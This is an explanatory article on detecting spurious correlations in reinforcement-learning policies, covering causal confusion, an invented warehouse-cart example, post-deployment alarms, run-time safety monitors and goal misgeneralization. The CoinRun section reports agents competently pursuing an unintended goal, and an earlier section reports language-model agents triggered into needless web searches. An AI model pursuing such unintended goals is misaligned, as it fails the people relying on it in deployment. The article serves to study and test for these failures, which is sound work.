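# Checking a reinforcement-learning policy for harmful spurious correlations before deployment

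## Spurious correlations in a trained policy

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program, called the agent, to make a series of decisions by rewarding it for good results. The agent may play a game, control a robot, or be a language model that can call tools such as web search. A spurious correlation is an association that holds in training but is not what makes an action right, so it may not hold elsewhere. An agent can earn full reward in training by following such an association, then fail in the first situation where the association does not hold.

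Causal confusion occurs when a policy learns to act on things that accompany the right action instead of the things that make it right. Researchers first studied it mainly in imitation learning, where a program copies an expert's recorded decisions. *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration* (Lyle, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed that it also arises when an agent gathers its own experience but explores too little to find out which associations are causal.

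### Policies, features and return

At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action, and then receives a numerical reward and a new observation. Its policy, usually written π, is the rule that maps observations to actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions, where a state is the situation the agent is in. In the simplest problems the observation reveals the whole state, so the distinction between observation and state doesn't matter.

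A state can usually be broken down into features, such as a position, a speed or the colour of a traffic light. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) treats each state as one combination of feature values. A policy doesn't have to use every feature. A neural network policy can learn to ignore any feature it doesn't need, and which features it needs depends on what happened in training.

The return is the total reward an agent collects over an episode (one run of the task) or over a fixed number of steps. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the goal of training as choosing π to maximize the expected return from a starting state $s_0$:

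$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\,\middle|\, s_0\right]$$

Here $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. In training, the weights come from the training distribution, which describes the situations the agent meets and how often it meets them. Deployment may bring different situations, or the same ones in different proportions. A situation that never occurs in training has weight zero, so the policy's behaviour there has no effect on the quantity that training maximizes.

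The usual precaution is to test on situations held out from training. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Robert Kirk and colleagues, describes the gap between training and testing performance as a measure of how well a policy generalizes. That gap can only reflect differences between the training and test situations, so it will not reveal a policy's dependence on a spurious correlation that holds in both.

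### Spurious reliance and damaging reliance

A cue is a spuriously correlated feature. A policy shows spurious reliance when its actions change with the cue even though the task gives no reason for the change.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, give a precise version for language-model agents that choose between tools. Let $q$ be a question, $a$ a cue added to it, $T$ a tool, and $R = 1$ a correct final answer. The agent relies spuriously on the cue when two conditions hold:

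$$\pi(T \mid q, a) \gg \pi(T \mid q) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(R=1 \mid q, T) \le P(R=1 \mid q, \text{not } T)$$

The first condition is that the cue makes the agent much more likely to pick the tool, and the second is that the tool doesn't help with this question. The definition doesn't require the tool to do harm. An agent can run a pointless web search, ignore the result and still answer correctly.

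A spurious correlation can change which tools an agent uses while barely affecting its accuracy. In one set of experiments, researchers trained agents on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics questions, which benefit from running code. They attached a meaningless cue to every factual question, then put the same cue on mathematics questions. When the cue was a tag imitating a web-index record, agents searched the web on 40.1% of a set of school mathematics problems, against 0.9% of the same problems without the tag. Accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so anyone checking only final answers would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

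A second cue, an instruction about how to format the final answer, raised searches on those problems by only 9.5 percentage points, but accuracy was 81.6% with the instruction and 93.4% without it. The instruction may have lowered accuracy in other ways too, since the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the searches. Still, the size of the change in behaviour was a poor guide to the size of the drop in accuracy.

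Damaging reliance is spurious reliance that lowers return or causes harm in situations the policy may encounter. *CUPID* (2025) reports an example in a robot that learned from demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. The robot had to take a book from a shelf, sometimes with another book stacked on top of it. The demonstrations showed two ways of doing this, each more common with a particular background colour. With a white background, the robot often pulled the target book straight out even when a second book lay on it, and the second book fell. It succeeded in 44% of attempts, and in 84% after the researchers rebalanced the demonstrations to weaken the link between method and background.

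Whether relying on a spurious correlation is harmful therefore depends on where the policy will be deployed as well as on the policy itself. A robot that only ever worked in front of backgrounds that matched the right technique would perform no worse if it used the background to choose its technique.

The same feature can be a spurious cue in one state and necessary information in another, so a claim of spurious reliance has to specify the state as well as the feature. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) gives a medical example in which a system assigns treatment based on a patient's condition and whether the patient has arm pain. Heart attacks and arm pain go together in the training data, so the system learns to recommend emergency care for arm pain, even when the patient has only a minor arm injury. The policy should ignore arm pain in a heart-attack patient, because the pain is a side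 effect of the condition that requires urgent care, but arm pain is important in choosing treatment for an injured arm. Removing the feature from the input would stop the system from recommending emergency care because of arm pain, but it would also remove information needed to treat arm injuries.

### Observing a feature and setting it

One can test whether the medical system recommends urgent care because of the heart attack or because of the arm pain by taking a heart-attack patient, forcing the arm-pain feature to "absent", and seeing what the system recommends. Setting a feature f to a chosen value v, regardless of what would normally determine it, is called an intervention and is written do(f = v). Gajcin and Dusparic write do(f → v; s) to specify the state s in which they intervene.

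Setting a feature to a value is different from observing cases where it already has that value. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, illustrates this with an invented population. Half the people exercise, and they never become overweight or get heart disease. Each person who doesn't exercise has a 1/3 chance of being overweight and, independently, a 1/3 chance of heart disease. The risk of heart disease across the population is therefore 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Among people observed to be overweight it is 1/3, because only people who don't exercise are overweight. If everyone were instead made overweight, the risk would still be 1/6, because the same people would exercise as before and weight has no effect on heart disease in this population.

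*Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 2013) gives the general rule for interventions. It models the world as a list of equations, one for each variable, that determine the variable's value from others. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the paper's example, the use of a garden sprinkler depends on the season. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably hasn't rained, but someone who switches it on can infer neither, although the pavement gets wet in both cases.

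Setting a variable breaks a correlation by deleting the equation that determines that variable, so it matters which variable one sets. If A causes B, setting B to a fixed value breaks their correlation, but setting A does not, because B still depends on A.

### An invented example: the parcel cart

In this made-up example, a warehouse cart delivers parcels to four bays. Each parcel has a coloured sticker and a printed code, A, B, C or D, which determines the right bay. In training, the four codes are equally common, and a labelling machine picks the sticker from the code, so A is always red, B blue, C green and D yellow. The cart earns a reward of 1 for delivering to the right bay and 0 otherwise. One delivery in a hundred fails for reasons unrelated to code or colour, such as a jammed wheel.

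One policy reads the code on a parcel and goes to the bay for that code. Another reads the sticker and goes to the bay that matched that colour in training. Both choose the same bay for every training parcel, so each has an expected return of 99 over an episode of 100 parcels. Because their actions are identical, any given record of deliveries and rewards also has the same probability under both policies. A million more parcels from the training distribution would not help to tell the policies apart, and neither would a more sophisticated statistic computed from the results.

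These are not the only two candidates. Four codes and four colours make 16 combinations, of which training contains four. If a policy has a fixed choice of bay for each combination, its choices for the other 12 don't affect its training return. This means 4¹², or 16,777,216, policies deliver the training parcels perfectly apart from the jammed wheels. They all earn the same training reward, so which one training produces depends on other things, such as whether the network picks up colour more easily than small print.

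The do-notation shows what is missing. If someone observes a red sticker in training, the probability that bay A is right equals 1. If someone puts red stickers on parcels without regard to their codes, it equals 1/4:

$$P(\text{bay A is right} \mid \text{colour} = \text{red}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{bay A is right} \mid do(\text{colour} = \text{red})) = \tfrac14$$

*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains the smallest model of this kind. A hidden variable equals 1 with probability p, and X and Y both copy it. If X is observed to be 1, Y is certain to be 1, but setting X to 1 leaves the probability that Y is 1 at p. In the warehouse, the code corresponds to the hidden variable, but the cart can read it.

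A tester can distinguish the two carts, which a million parcels with matching stickers could not do, by replacing the stickers on 20 parcels with ones of the wrong colour. This is a crossed test, in which the cue indicates one bay and the task requires another. The colour-reading cart delivers all 20 parcels to the wrong place. The code-reading cart, with its 1% failure rate, should make about 0.2 errors and has an 82% chance of making none. The tester has to change the sticker rather than the code, because if the code changes before the parcel reaches the labelling machine, the machine applies a matching sticker and the correlation remains.

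A nearly perfect correlation is almost as hard to detect as a perfect one. Suppose one training parcel in a thousand had the wrong sticker. The colour-reading policy would then succeed on 98.9% of parcels instead of 99%, and a tester comparing overall success rates would need roughly 85,000 parcels per policy before the gap reached twice its standard error. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) make the general point that a causally confused policy may falsely appear optimal in training if most of the data contain the correlation. A tester who already suspected the stickers could expose the colour-reading policy at once by looking separately at the mismatched parcels, about 85 of the 85,000.

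### Correlations that the policy creates

The labelling machine produced the correlation in the warehouse, but sometimes the agent's own behaviour produces it. Suau and colleagues built a T-shaped maze in which the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of that colour. It earns +1 at the right goal and −1 at the wrong one, and loses 0.1 per step. It sees the signal only once but can remember it. Early in training the agent wanders, so it has to remember the signal to choose correctly. Once it has settled on a separate path for each colour, its location shows which signal it received, and it can forget the signal without losing any reward.

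This is called policy confounding, and do-notation applies here too. When the trained agent reaches the green goal by following its own policy, its reward is always +1. If an intervention places it there instead, the reward may be +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

They then put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip from one path to the other. For agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that learns from the current policy's own recent experience, returns in both mazes rose at first. As the agents committed to their paths, their return in the icy maze began to fall, while the habit did no harm in the original maze. But agents trained with DQN, an algorithm that reuses stored experience from earlier policies, did well in both mazes when the store of experience was large enough. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, later found that scoring each action relative to the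 average for its state, a common part of training algorithms, also reduces the problem.

These mazes are deliberately simple, and Suau and colleagues leave open how strong the effect is in realistic settings. The case is awkward for testing because slipping from one path to the other leads only to routes that were possible in the original maze. The trained agent never took those routes, so a tester who watched it run in the original maze would not have seen them.

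Testers can discover that a policy depends on a cue before release by breaking the correlation on purpose, as the 20 relabelled parcels do. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that this check is necessary even for a policy that performs optimally in its experimental setting. The dependence can also be discovered after release, when something else breaks the correlation. For example, a new supplier ships stickers in different colours, and the operator learns of the problem once enough parcels have arrived at the wrong bays to show up in the delivery figures.

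## Finding the problem after deployment, from a drop in performance

Post-hoc detection is discovering a policy's reliance on a cue from a drop in performance after deployment. The operator needs a baseline that records normal performance, a measure to follow, a rule for raising the alarm, and a way to work out what went wrong. In the warehouse, the baseline is 1% failed deliveries and the measure is the share of recent deliveries that failed. The rule might be to raise the alarm when five out of 50 deliveries fail. Somebody then starts the diagnosis by retrieving and inspecting those five parcels.

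### Setting the alarm

Choosing the alarm rule is hard because a policy with nothing wrong with it still sometimes performs badly. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, developed a rule for agents that no longer learn. They record the rewards from many normal episodes, then declare a deterioration when a weighted sum of new rewards falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, they repeatedly draw episodes at random from the record and compute the same sum for each draw. They pick the value that only a chosen fraction α of the draws fall below, so α is the probability of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

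The weights matter because some rewards in an episode vary much more than others, and rewards at different times tend to move together. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, these correlations lasted for hundreds of time steps. Greenberg and Mannor use

$$s = \mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma^{-1} X$$

where $X$ is the list of rewards, $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each reward and how it varies with the others. If the rewards are normally distributed and the drop is the same at every step, no test with the same false-alarm rate catches the drop more often. Take an episode with two independent rewards, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 9. The formula gives them weights of 1 and 1/9. A plain sum would need about 2.8 times as many episodes to detect the same small drop, since (1 + 1/9) × (1 + 9) / 2² ≈ 2.8.

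Another difficulty is that repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. An operator who runs a separate test each day with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 days (1 − 0.95²⁰). Greenberg and Mannor therefore add a procedure that limits false alarms over a whole run of episodes. After an alarm, the operator can take manual control, retrain the agent, stop it or begin a diagnosis.

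### How long the parcel cart takes to show a problem

Suppose the colour-reading cart is in service and a new supplier's stickers mismatch the codes on 10% of parcels. The cart fails on all of these and on 1% of the rest, so its failure rate is

$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.01 = 0.109$$

The fifth failure comes after 5/0.109 ≈ 46 parcels on average, compared with 500 for the code-reading cart. Raising an alarm at five failures in a block of 50 would give a false alarm in only about one block in 7,000. Detection is quick here, but four or five parcels are misdelivered by then.

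If only 0.5% of stickers mismatch, the failure rate rises to 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01 = 0.01495, or about 1.5%. Suppose the operator wants a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the change. The usual normal approximation for a one-sided test against a known 1% baseline gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99} + 0.842\sqrt{0.01495 \times 0.98505}}{0.01495 - 0.01}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}900$$

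Over 2,900 parcels, the code-reading cart should fail about 29 times and the colour-reading cart about 43 times, with the alarm set at 38 failures. At 100 parcels a day, this takes about a month, by which time about 14 parcels will have gone to the wrong bay because of their stickers. Halving the mismatch rate again nearly quadruples the wait, to about 10,800 parcels. These estimates hold only if the operator learns the result of every delivery at once. If the operator learns of misdelivered parcels only when a customer complains, the delay is longer.

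### Earlier research on causal confusion

In 2022, Gajcin and Dusparic wrote that existing approaches could detect spurious correlations in an agent's reasoning only after its performance dropped in an environment where the correlations didn't hold. The work they contrasted with their own mostly tried to stop agents from learning spurious correlations, rather than to inspect a finished policy.

Lyle and colleagues found that too little exploration causes this confusion even in some algorithms with PAC-MDP guarantees (mathematical limits on how often a learner acts far from optimally), and that the confusion can make an agent fail catastrophically when the situations it meets change mildly. They proposed an exploration strategy in which the agent tests causal hypotheses by interacting with its environment, and it avoided causal confusion better than existing methods. Such exploration can only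 help where the agent's actions can break the correlation. It would help in the T-shaped maze, where the agent could leave its usual path, but not in the warehouse, where the labelling machine assigns every sticker.

An agent that learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded experience, can't explore. Gupta and colleagues' method, active sampling, instead increases how often the learner sees rare records that might break a correlation. Nobody knows in advance which records those are, so in one version they train several value estimators and favour the records on which the estimates of an action's value differ most.

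They tested active sampling in a small traffic simulation where a yellow tile lit up whenever the car ahead was stopped. Following the tile was optimal for 98% of the data. With ordinary random sampling, agents that saw the tile needed four times as many training steps as agents that never saw it to reach the same solution. Active sampling almost eliminated this difference. In Enduro, a racing game, it also raised the best score by about 40% when the screen displayed the agent's previous action. Only a few of the 20 Atari games that Gupta and colleagues modified in this way produced causal confusion.

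They could see the confusion because they had built test scenarios to reveal it. One of their datasets had 6,000 maze episodes with the goal in the top-right corner and 200 with the goal in a random place. If the test mazes had followed the same mix, the test reward would have levelled off after 10,000 to 20,000 training steps. Anyone who stopped training then would have had an agent that did worse than it could have with more training when the goal was not in the corner.

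The contrast that Gajcin and Dusparic draw is less sharp than it sounds, because their own check also looks for a drop in return. They produce the drop on purpose, without misdelivering any parcels, in an alternative environment (a copy of the task in which an intervention has broken a correlation). They then compare the result with that of a reference policy that learned without the suspect cue. If the reference policy succeeds where the original fails, the tester also knows that the altered task is possible. An operator who has only the delivery figures cannot make this comparison.

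### Causes that a drop does not identify, and failures without a drop

An operator can't tell from a drop in return alone what caused it. Greenberg and Mannor produced drops in HalfCheetah by changing gravity, the robot's mass and the penalty for large actions. None of these changes involves a spurious correlation, but an operator monitoring rewards would get the same kind of alarm as if one did. A cart with a worn wheel and a cart that reads stickers could have identical failure rates.

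The operator can tell these explanations apart by sorting deliveries according to a suspected cue. With 10% of stickers mismatched, about 92% of the colour-reading cart's failures involve a mismatched parcel, and the failure rate on the other parcels is still 1%. But somebody has to suspect the stickers and have a record of their colours. For robots that learn from demonstrations, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a way to trace failures back to the training demonstrations that most influenced them. This may reveal a cue nobody had suspected, but a policy trained by trial and error has no demonstrations to trace.

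Relying on a spurious correlation doesn't always lower performance. The language-model agents' needless web searches, for example, barely changed their accuracy. Rare but severe failures are more worrying. Suppose one parcel in 10,000 holds a corrosive chemical and has a mismatched sticker, while every other sticker is correct. The colour-reading cart's failure rate rises from 1% to 1.0099%. Using the same test, the operator would need about 6.3 million parcels to detect the change, and by then the cart would have taken about 630 corrosive parcels to the wrong bay. Counting chemical parcels separately would reveal the problem much sooner, but the operator would have to anticipate the danger to do so.

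A large advantage of monitoring over testing before release is that it can catch the effects of correlations nobody thought to test. Testers can break only the correlations they have chosen or stumbled upon, but others break during deployment. Greenberg and Mannor's test needs no list of cues and no access to the policy's workings. It also measures performance in the situations the policy actually meets, in the proportions in which they occur.

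### Monitors that raise an alarm during a run

Waiting for a drop in average return means accepting some failures first. Run-time monitors are designed to raise an alarm within a single episode, early enough for someone to intervene. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) presents one for agents that estimate the future reward of each available action, known as its Q-value. The monitor divides each Q-value by a chosen number $d$, rounds up, and groups states that give the same results for every action. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, this reduced 424,962 states to 1,659 groups.

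The monitor then uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of a set of decision trees, to estimate the probability of a safety violation from the groups visited so far. The alarm goes off when the upper end of a 95% confidence interval around that estimate reaches 50%. The researchers trained the forest on 2,200 to 4,000 episodes per task, of which 215 to 279 were unsafe. They then ran 1,000 new episodes of each task.

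| Task and safety violation | Violations predicted | False alarms (share of safe episodes) | Average steps left at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole: cart moves too far from the centre | 99 of 99 | 11 (1%) | 104.5 |
| Mountain-Car: car crosses the left border | 132 of 132 | 2 (0.2%) | 74.2 |
| Highway Driving: car hits another vehicle | 40 of 59 | 46 (4.8%) | 3.1 |

The highway results are much weaker, with 19 missed collisions and about as many false alarms as correct predictions. The researchers also let every episode run to its end, so they measured how early the warnings came but not whether anyone could have prevented the violations.

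Spurious correlations pose a more basic problem for reading Q-values. If the colour-reading cart's Q-values depend only on the sticker, they are the same for a red sticker whether the code is A or B. SMARLA could not then distinguish a parcel the cart is about to misdeliver from one it will deliver correctly.

More recent monitors for robots set their thresholds from successful runs, using a technique called conformal prediction, so this step requires no examples of failure. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a simple version, which takes the highest warning score from each successful run. With 99 such runs and a false-alarm limit of 5%, the threshold is the 95th-smallest of these scores. A new successful run from the same conditions has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) uses a version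 in which the warning score is the predicted probability of failure and the threshold changes during the run.

The limit applies to false alarms and doesn't bound the number of failures the monitor will miss. It also requires the new runs to be exchangeable with the earlier ones, or roughly, to come from the same conditions. A change of sticker supplier could violate that assumption just when the operator needs the monitor. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges this problem but reports that scores on successful runs stayed stable when the robot moved to unfamiliar tasks. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) treats its error level as only approximate even under exchangeability, because it omits a correction for the finite number of runs.

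*ProbGuard* (Wang, 2025) estimates the probability that a language-model agent will stay safe from its current state and intervenes when that probability falls too low. In driving tests, the monitor warned of traffic violations and collisions up to 15.84 seconds ahead, at a threshold that produced no false alarms. That figure is the maximum, so it doesn't show how much warning an operator could usually expect.

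Other monitors look for unfamiliar situations instead of predicting failure. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that learns how one state normally leads to the next and raises an alarm when a transition doesn't fit. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) compares predicted observations and rewards with the real ones and flags errors more than three standard deviations from their recent average. It tracks both kinds of error because rewards can be delayed or rare, and errors in predicted observations don't show whether performance has dropped.

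These detectors can need little computation. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used just two statistics, an episode's average and its similarity to a summary of training, and reported about 600 times less computation than earlier detectors with roughly five percentage points more accuracy. In the warehouse, averages alone would not reveal that somebody had shuffled the stickers, because each colour would remain as common as before. A detector that recognized unfamiliar combinations of code and colour could raise an alarm at the first mismatched parcel, before the cart delivered it. But it would raise the same alarm for the code-reading cart, which would deliver the parcel correctly.

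## Choosing which correlations to test

A tester who wants to break correlations on purpose has to decide which ones. A task with 20 features has 190 pairs, and each pair may behave differently in different situations. Researchers have traced spurious reliance to a few training conditions, so a tester can narrow the choice by checking whether the policy was trained under any of them.

### Demonstrations that contain effects of the expert's actions

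Many policies learn from recorded demonstrations before they learn from reward, and the recordings can contain effects of the expert's own actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car that learns to drive from images of the windscreen and dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so a network can match the recordings closely by braking when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so the network has no cue to start braking. The same network drives better if it is trained with the dashboard covered, because it then has to rely on seeing pedestrians in the road.

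The problem can arise whenever an observation contains traces of earlier actions. If an expert changes action once every 50 frames, a policy that always repeats the previous action will match 98% of the recorded frames without ever starting or stopping anything by itself. Held-out recordings don't expose this because the previous actions in them also come from the expert, whereas after release they come from the policy.

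De Haan and colleagues measured the effect by training pairs of policies on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. Both policies in a pair learned from the same demonstrations, but one also saw the previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a number on the screen. The policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action predicted held-out expert actions better than the other policy but played worse.

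The same pattern appears in driving results that Dequan Wang and colleagues published, using a realistic video game. A policy that saw the car's past positions fitted held-out demonstrations better than one that didn't, but it averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other policy. Although the collision counts varied a lot between runs, a team that chose between the two policies by their fit to held-out recordings would have picked the one with the higher average.

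Later reinforcement learning can correct such a mistake, since a car that waits for its own brake light before braking will crash and lose reward. A policy that learns only from stored data gets no such correction, though even then the mistake appeared in only a few of Gupta and colleagues' 20 Atari games. Traces of earlier actions therefore belong on the list of possible problems, and a test is needed to show whether the policy relies on them.

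### Habits that the policy forms

An agent can also create a misleading correlation through its own behaviour, as in the T-shaped maze, where its path revealed which signal it had seen. Suau and colleagues define this policy confounding formally. Let Φ(s) be the features of state s that the agent keeps track of, after dropping the rest. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some states $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ and some action $a_t$, at least one of these holds:

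$$R^\pi(\Phi(s_t), a_t) \neq R^\pi(do(\Phi(s_t)), a_t)$$

$$P^\pi(\Phi(s_{t+1}) \mid \Phi(s_t), a_t) \neq P^\pi(\Phi(s_{t+1}) \mid do(\Phi(s_t)), a_t)$$

The first line compares rewards, and the second compares what happens next. On the left of each line, the agent has reached the features' values by following π. On the right, an intervention has set those values, so the dropped features can take any value compatible with them. A difference between the two sides means the policy has linked the features the agent tracks to those it has dropped.

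In the Key2Door maze, for example, the agent has to pick up a key near the start of a corridor and open a door at the far end, but its current observation doesn't show whether it has the key. In training it always starts at the key's end and soon learns to collect the key on the way. From then on, being near the door means having the key, so the agent can track only its location. If Φ contains only the location, the agent always opens the door when it gets there by following its policy, but it may not have the key if an intervention puts it there.

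The researchers tested this by starting the agent in the second-to-last cell. PPO agents got worse at this version as they settled on their usual route, just as they had in the icy maze.

Such habits usually form late in training, when the agent keeps repeating the same few routes. In the T-shaped maze, DQN agents avoided them when they stored 100,000 past experiences. With a store of 10,000, they did so only if they kept taking random actions 10% of the time. Replacing 20% of the PPO agents' actions with random ones also worked in the maze but was not enough in Key2Door, presumably because an agent that always starts near the key rarely reaches the door without it.

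A tester should suspect any variable that changes with progress through an episode. Suau and colleagues cite earlier reports of agents that relied on such variables, namely timers, their own posture or sequences of past actions.

### A goal that stays in the same place

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

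Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those of training. In a loss of capability, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck. A capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that stops working, so a tester should first check the correlations that could cause goal misgeneralization.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for whether an agent is seeking a goal or has lost its way. It compares how probable the agent's path would be under a range of goal-seeking policies and under a range of simple fixed rules. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent walking to the goal's old position was seeking a goal, and 0.0674 for an agent that had lost its way. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

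They then trained more agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a larger share of the levels. Moving it in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and moving it more often reduced it further. A tester should therefore find out whether a goal moved at all in training, since a few exceptions can make a large difference.

How much the goal's position varies also affects whether agents rely on it. In a maze game where the goal was always in the top-right corner, agents learned to go to that corner. When the researchers gradually enlarged the region in which the goal could appear, agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

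When the goal is fixed during training, several cues can correlate with it. The CoinRun agents might have learned to go right or to go to the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. The agents went through it and kept going right in all 114 episodes in which they reached it, so a tester who had listed only the wall would have tested the wrong cue.

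The ratio of one object to another can stay constant across training levels, just as an object's location can. In another game, agents used keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to recognize than the real goal or offers more frequent progress.

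### Hidden causes that link two features

Two features can be correlated because something outside the observation affects both. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi et al., 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that encounters heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness and traffic both follow the daily cycle of sunlight and human activity, but neither causes the other. A policy that learned the usual pattern could fail if a special event brings heavy traffic at night.

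Ding and colleagues distinguish two kinds of correlation. A distraction correlation links a feature that matters for the task to one that doesn't. A composition correlation links two features that both matter, so that training covers only some of their combinations. They built four tasks of each kind in driving and robot-arm simulators. In Brightness, a distraction task, the number of vehicles is correlated with whether it is day or night. In Door, a composition task, the position of the handle is correlated with the position of the door.

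The table gives the reward of SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, after the researchers changed the correlation. SAC's reward in training conditions is 1.00 on every task.

| Distraction task | Reward after the change | Composition task | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | Behavior | 0.13 |
| CarType | 0.63 | Crossing | 0.81 |
| Lift | 0.58 | Stack | 0.26 |
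| Wipe | 0.16 | Door | 0.08 |

Distraction and composition correlations can both cause severe failures, but they need different remedies. Penalizing the policy for using many inputs made it more robust to distraction correlations but did not help with composition correlations. A door-opening policy, for example, needs the positions of both the door and the handle, so hiding one of them would not solve the problem. For composition correlations, the list should name the combinations that were missing from training.

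Training with small random disturbances does not replace a list of correlations to test. On Lift, a version of SAC trained with random noise scored 0.31 after the change, compared with 0.58 for ordinary SAC and 0.98 for Ding and colleagues' method. During training, their method takes a recorded state and replaces one feature with the value from another state that differs strongly in that feature but little in the others. This targets correlations between features, which small noise mostly leaves in place.

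### Predicting preferences from the training history

A tester can't tell which of two features a policy will follow just from knowing that they were correlated in training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict this from the training history. Their agents walk through randomly generated 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent gets 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it, with a limit of 200 steps.

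The three colours and four shapes made 12 possible goals. The researchers trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of each agent on each of the eight red or black goals. This produced 108 agents (12 + 12 × 8) for their first analysis. They later trained 190 more, using mazes that could also contain an unrewarded distractor object, for a total of 298.

Preferences were measured by putting two objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first. Adding a fourth colour and two more shapes brought the number of objects to 24, or 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair.

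The preferences turned out to be fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}$$

They fitted the scores on three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the preferred object in the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of the held-out pairs, averaged over all agents and excluding near-ties.

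Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour. A cross had the strongest influence and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in a different maze game. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way. The networks and objects differed between the two studies, so a tester can't assume which of shape or colour will have more influence.

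Goals from early training also persisted. An agent that trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more strongly and learned less about the new feature. For example, training on a red cross after a red diamond strengthened the preference for red and produced only a weak preference for crosses. The list should therefore include cues from every training stage if the policy had several, as language models usually do.

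Brown and Young's prediction method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers. These determine a value v for each object, and the agent is more likely to choose an object with a higher value. The method simulates training by adjusting the ten numbers, step by step, to make reaching the goal more likely. A second training stage, if there is one, starts from the numbers the first stage produced.

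For a stage without distractors, their equations give a simple rule for the value of any object x after training on goal g:

$$v_x^{\text{new}} = v_x + \frac{k(x,g)}{k(g,g)}\left(\frac{1}{\tau} - v_g\right)$$

Here k measures how similarly two objects affect the agent, and 1/τ is the goal's value at the end of the stage. The researchers estimated k, τ and the starting values from the choices of agents they had already trained.

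For example, with the fitted numbers, training an agent on a red cross raises the value of the red cross by about 2.82, from −1.38 to 1.43 (1/τ). A blue cross gets 63% of that increase and goes from −1.19 to 0.57. A red diamond gets 29% and goes from −1.76 to −0.94. In a maze with a blue cross and a red diamond, the model predicts that the agent will reach the blue cross first in 56% of episodes, the red diamond first in 12% and neither in 32%.

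The same rule explains why an agent learns less about a new feature when it appears with one the agent has already learned. If the agent had trained on a red diamond first, the red cross would start with some value from being red. Its value would then rise by about 1.5 instead of 2.82, so the cross shape would gain only about half as much.

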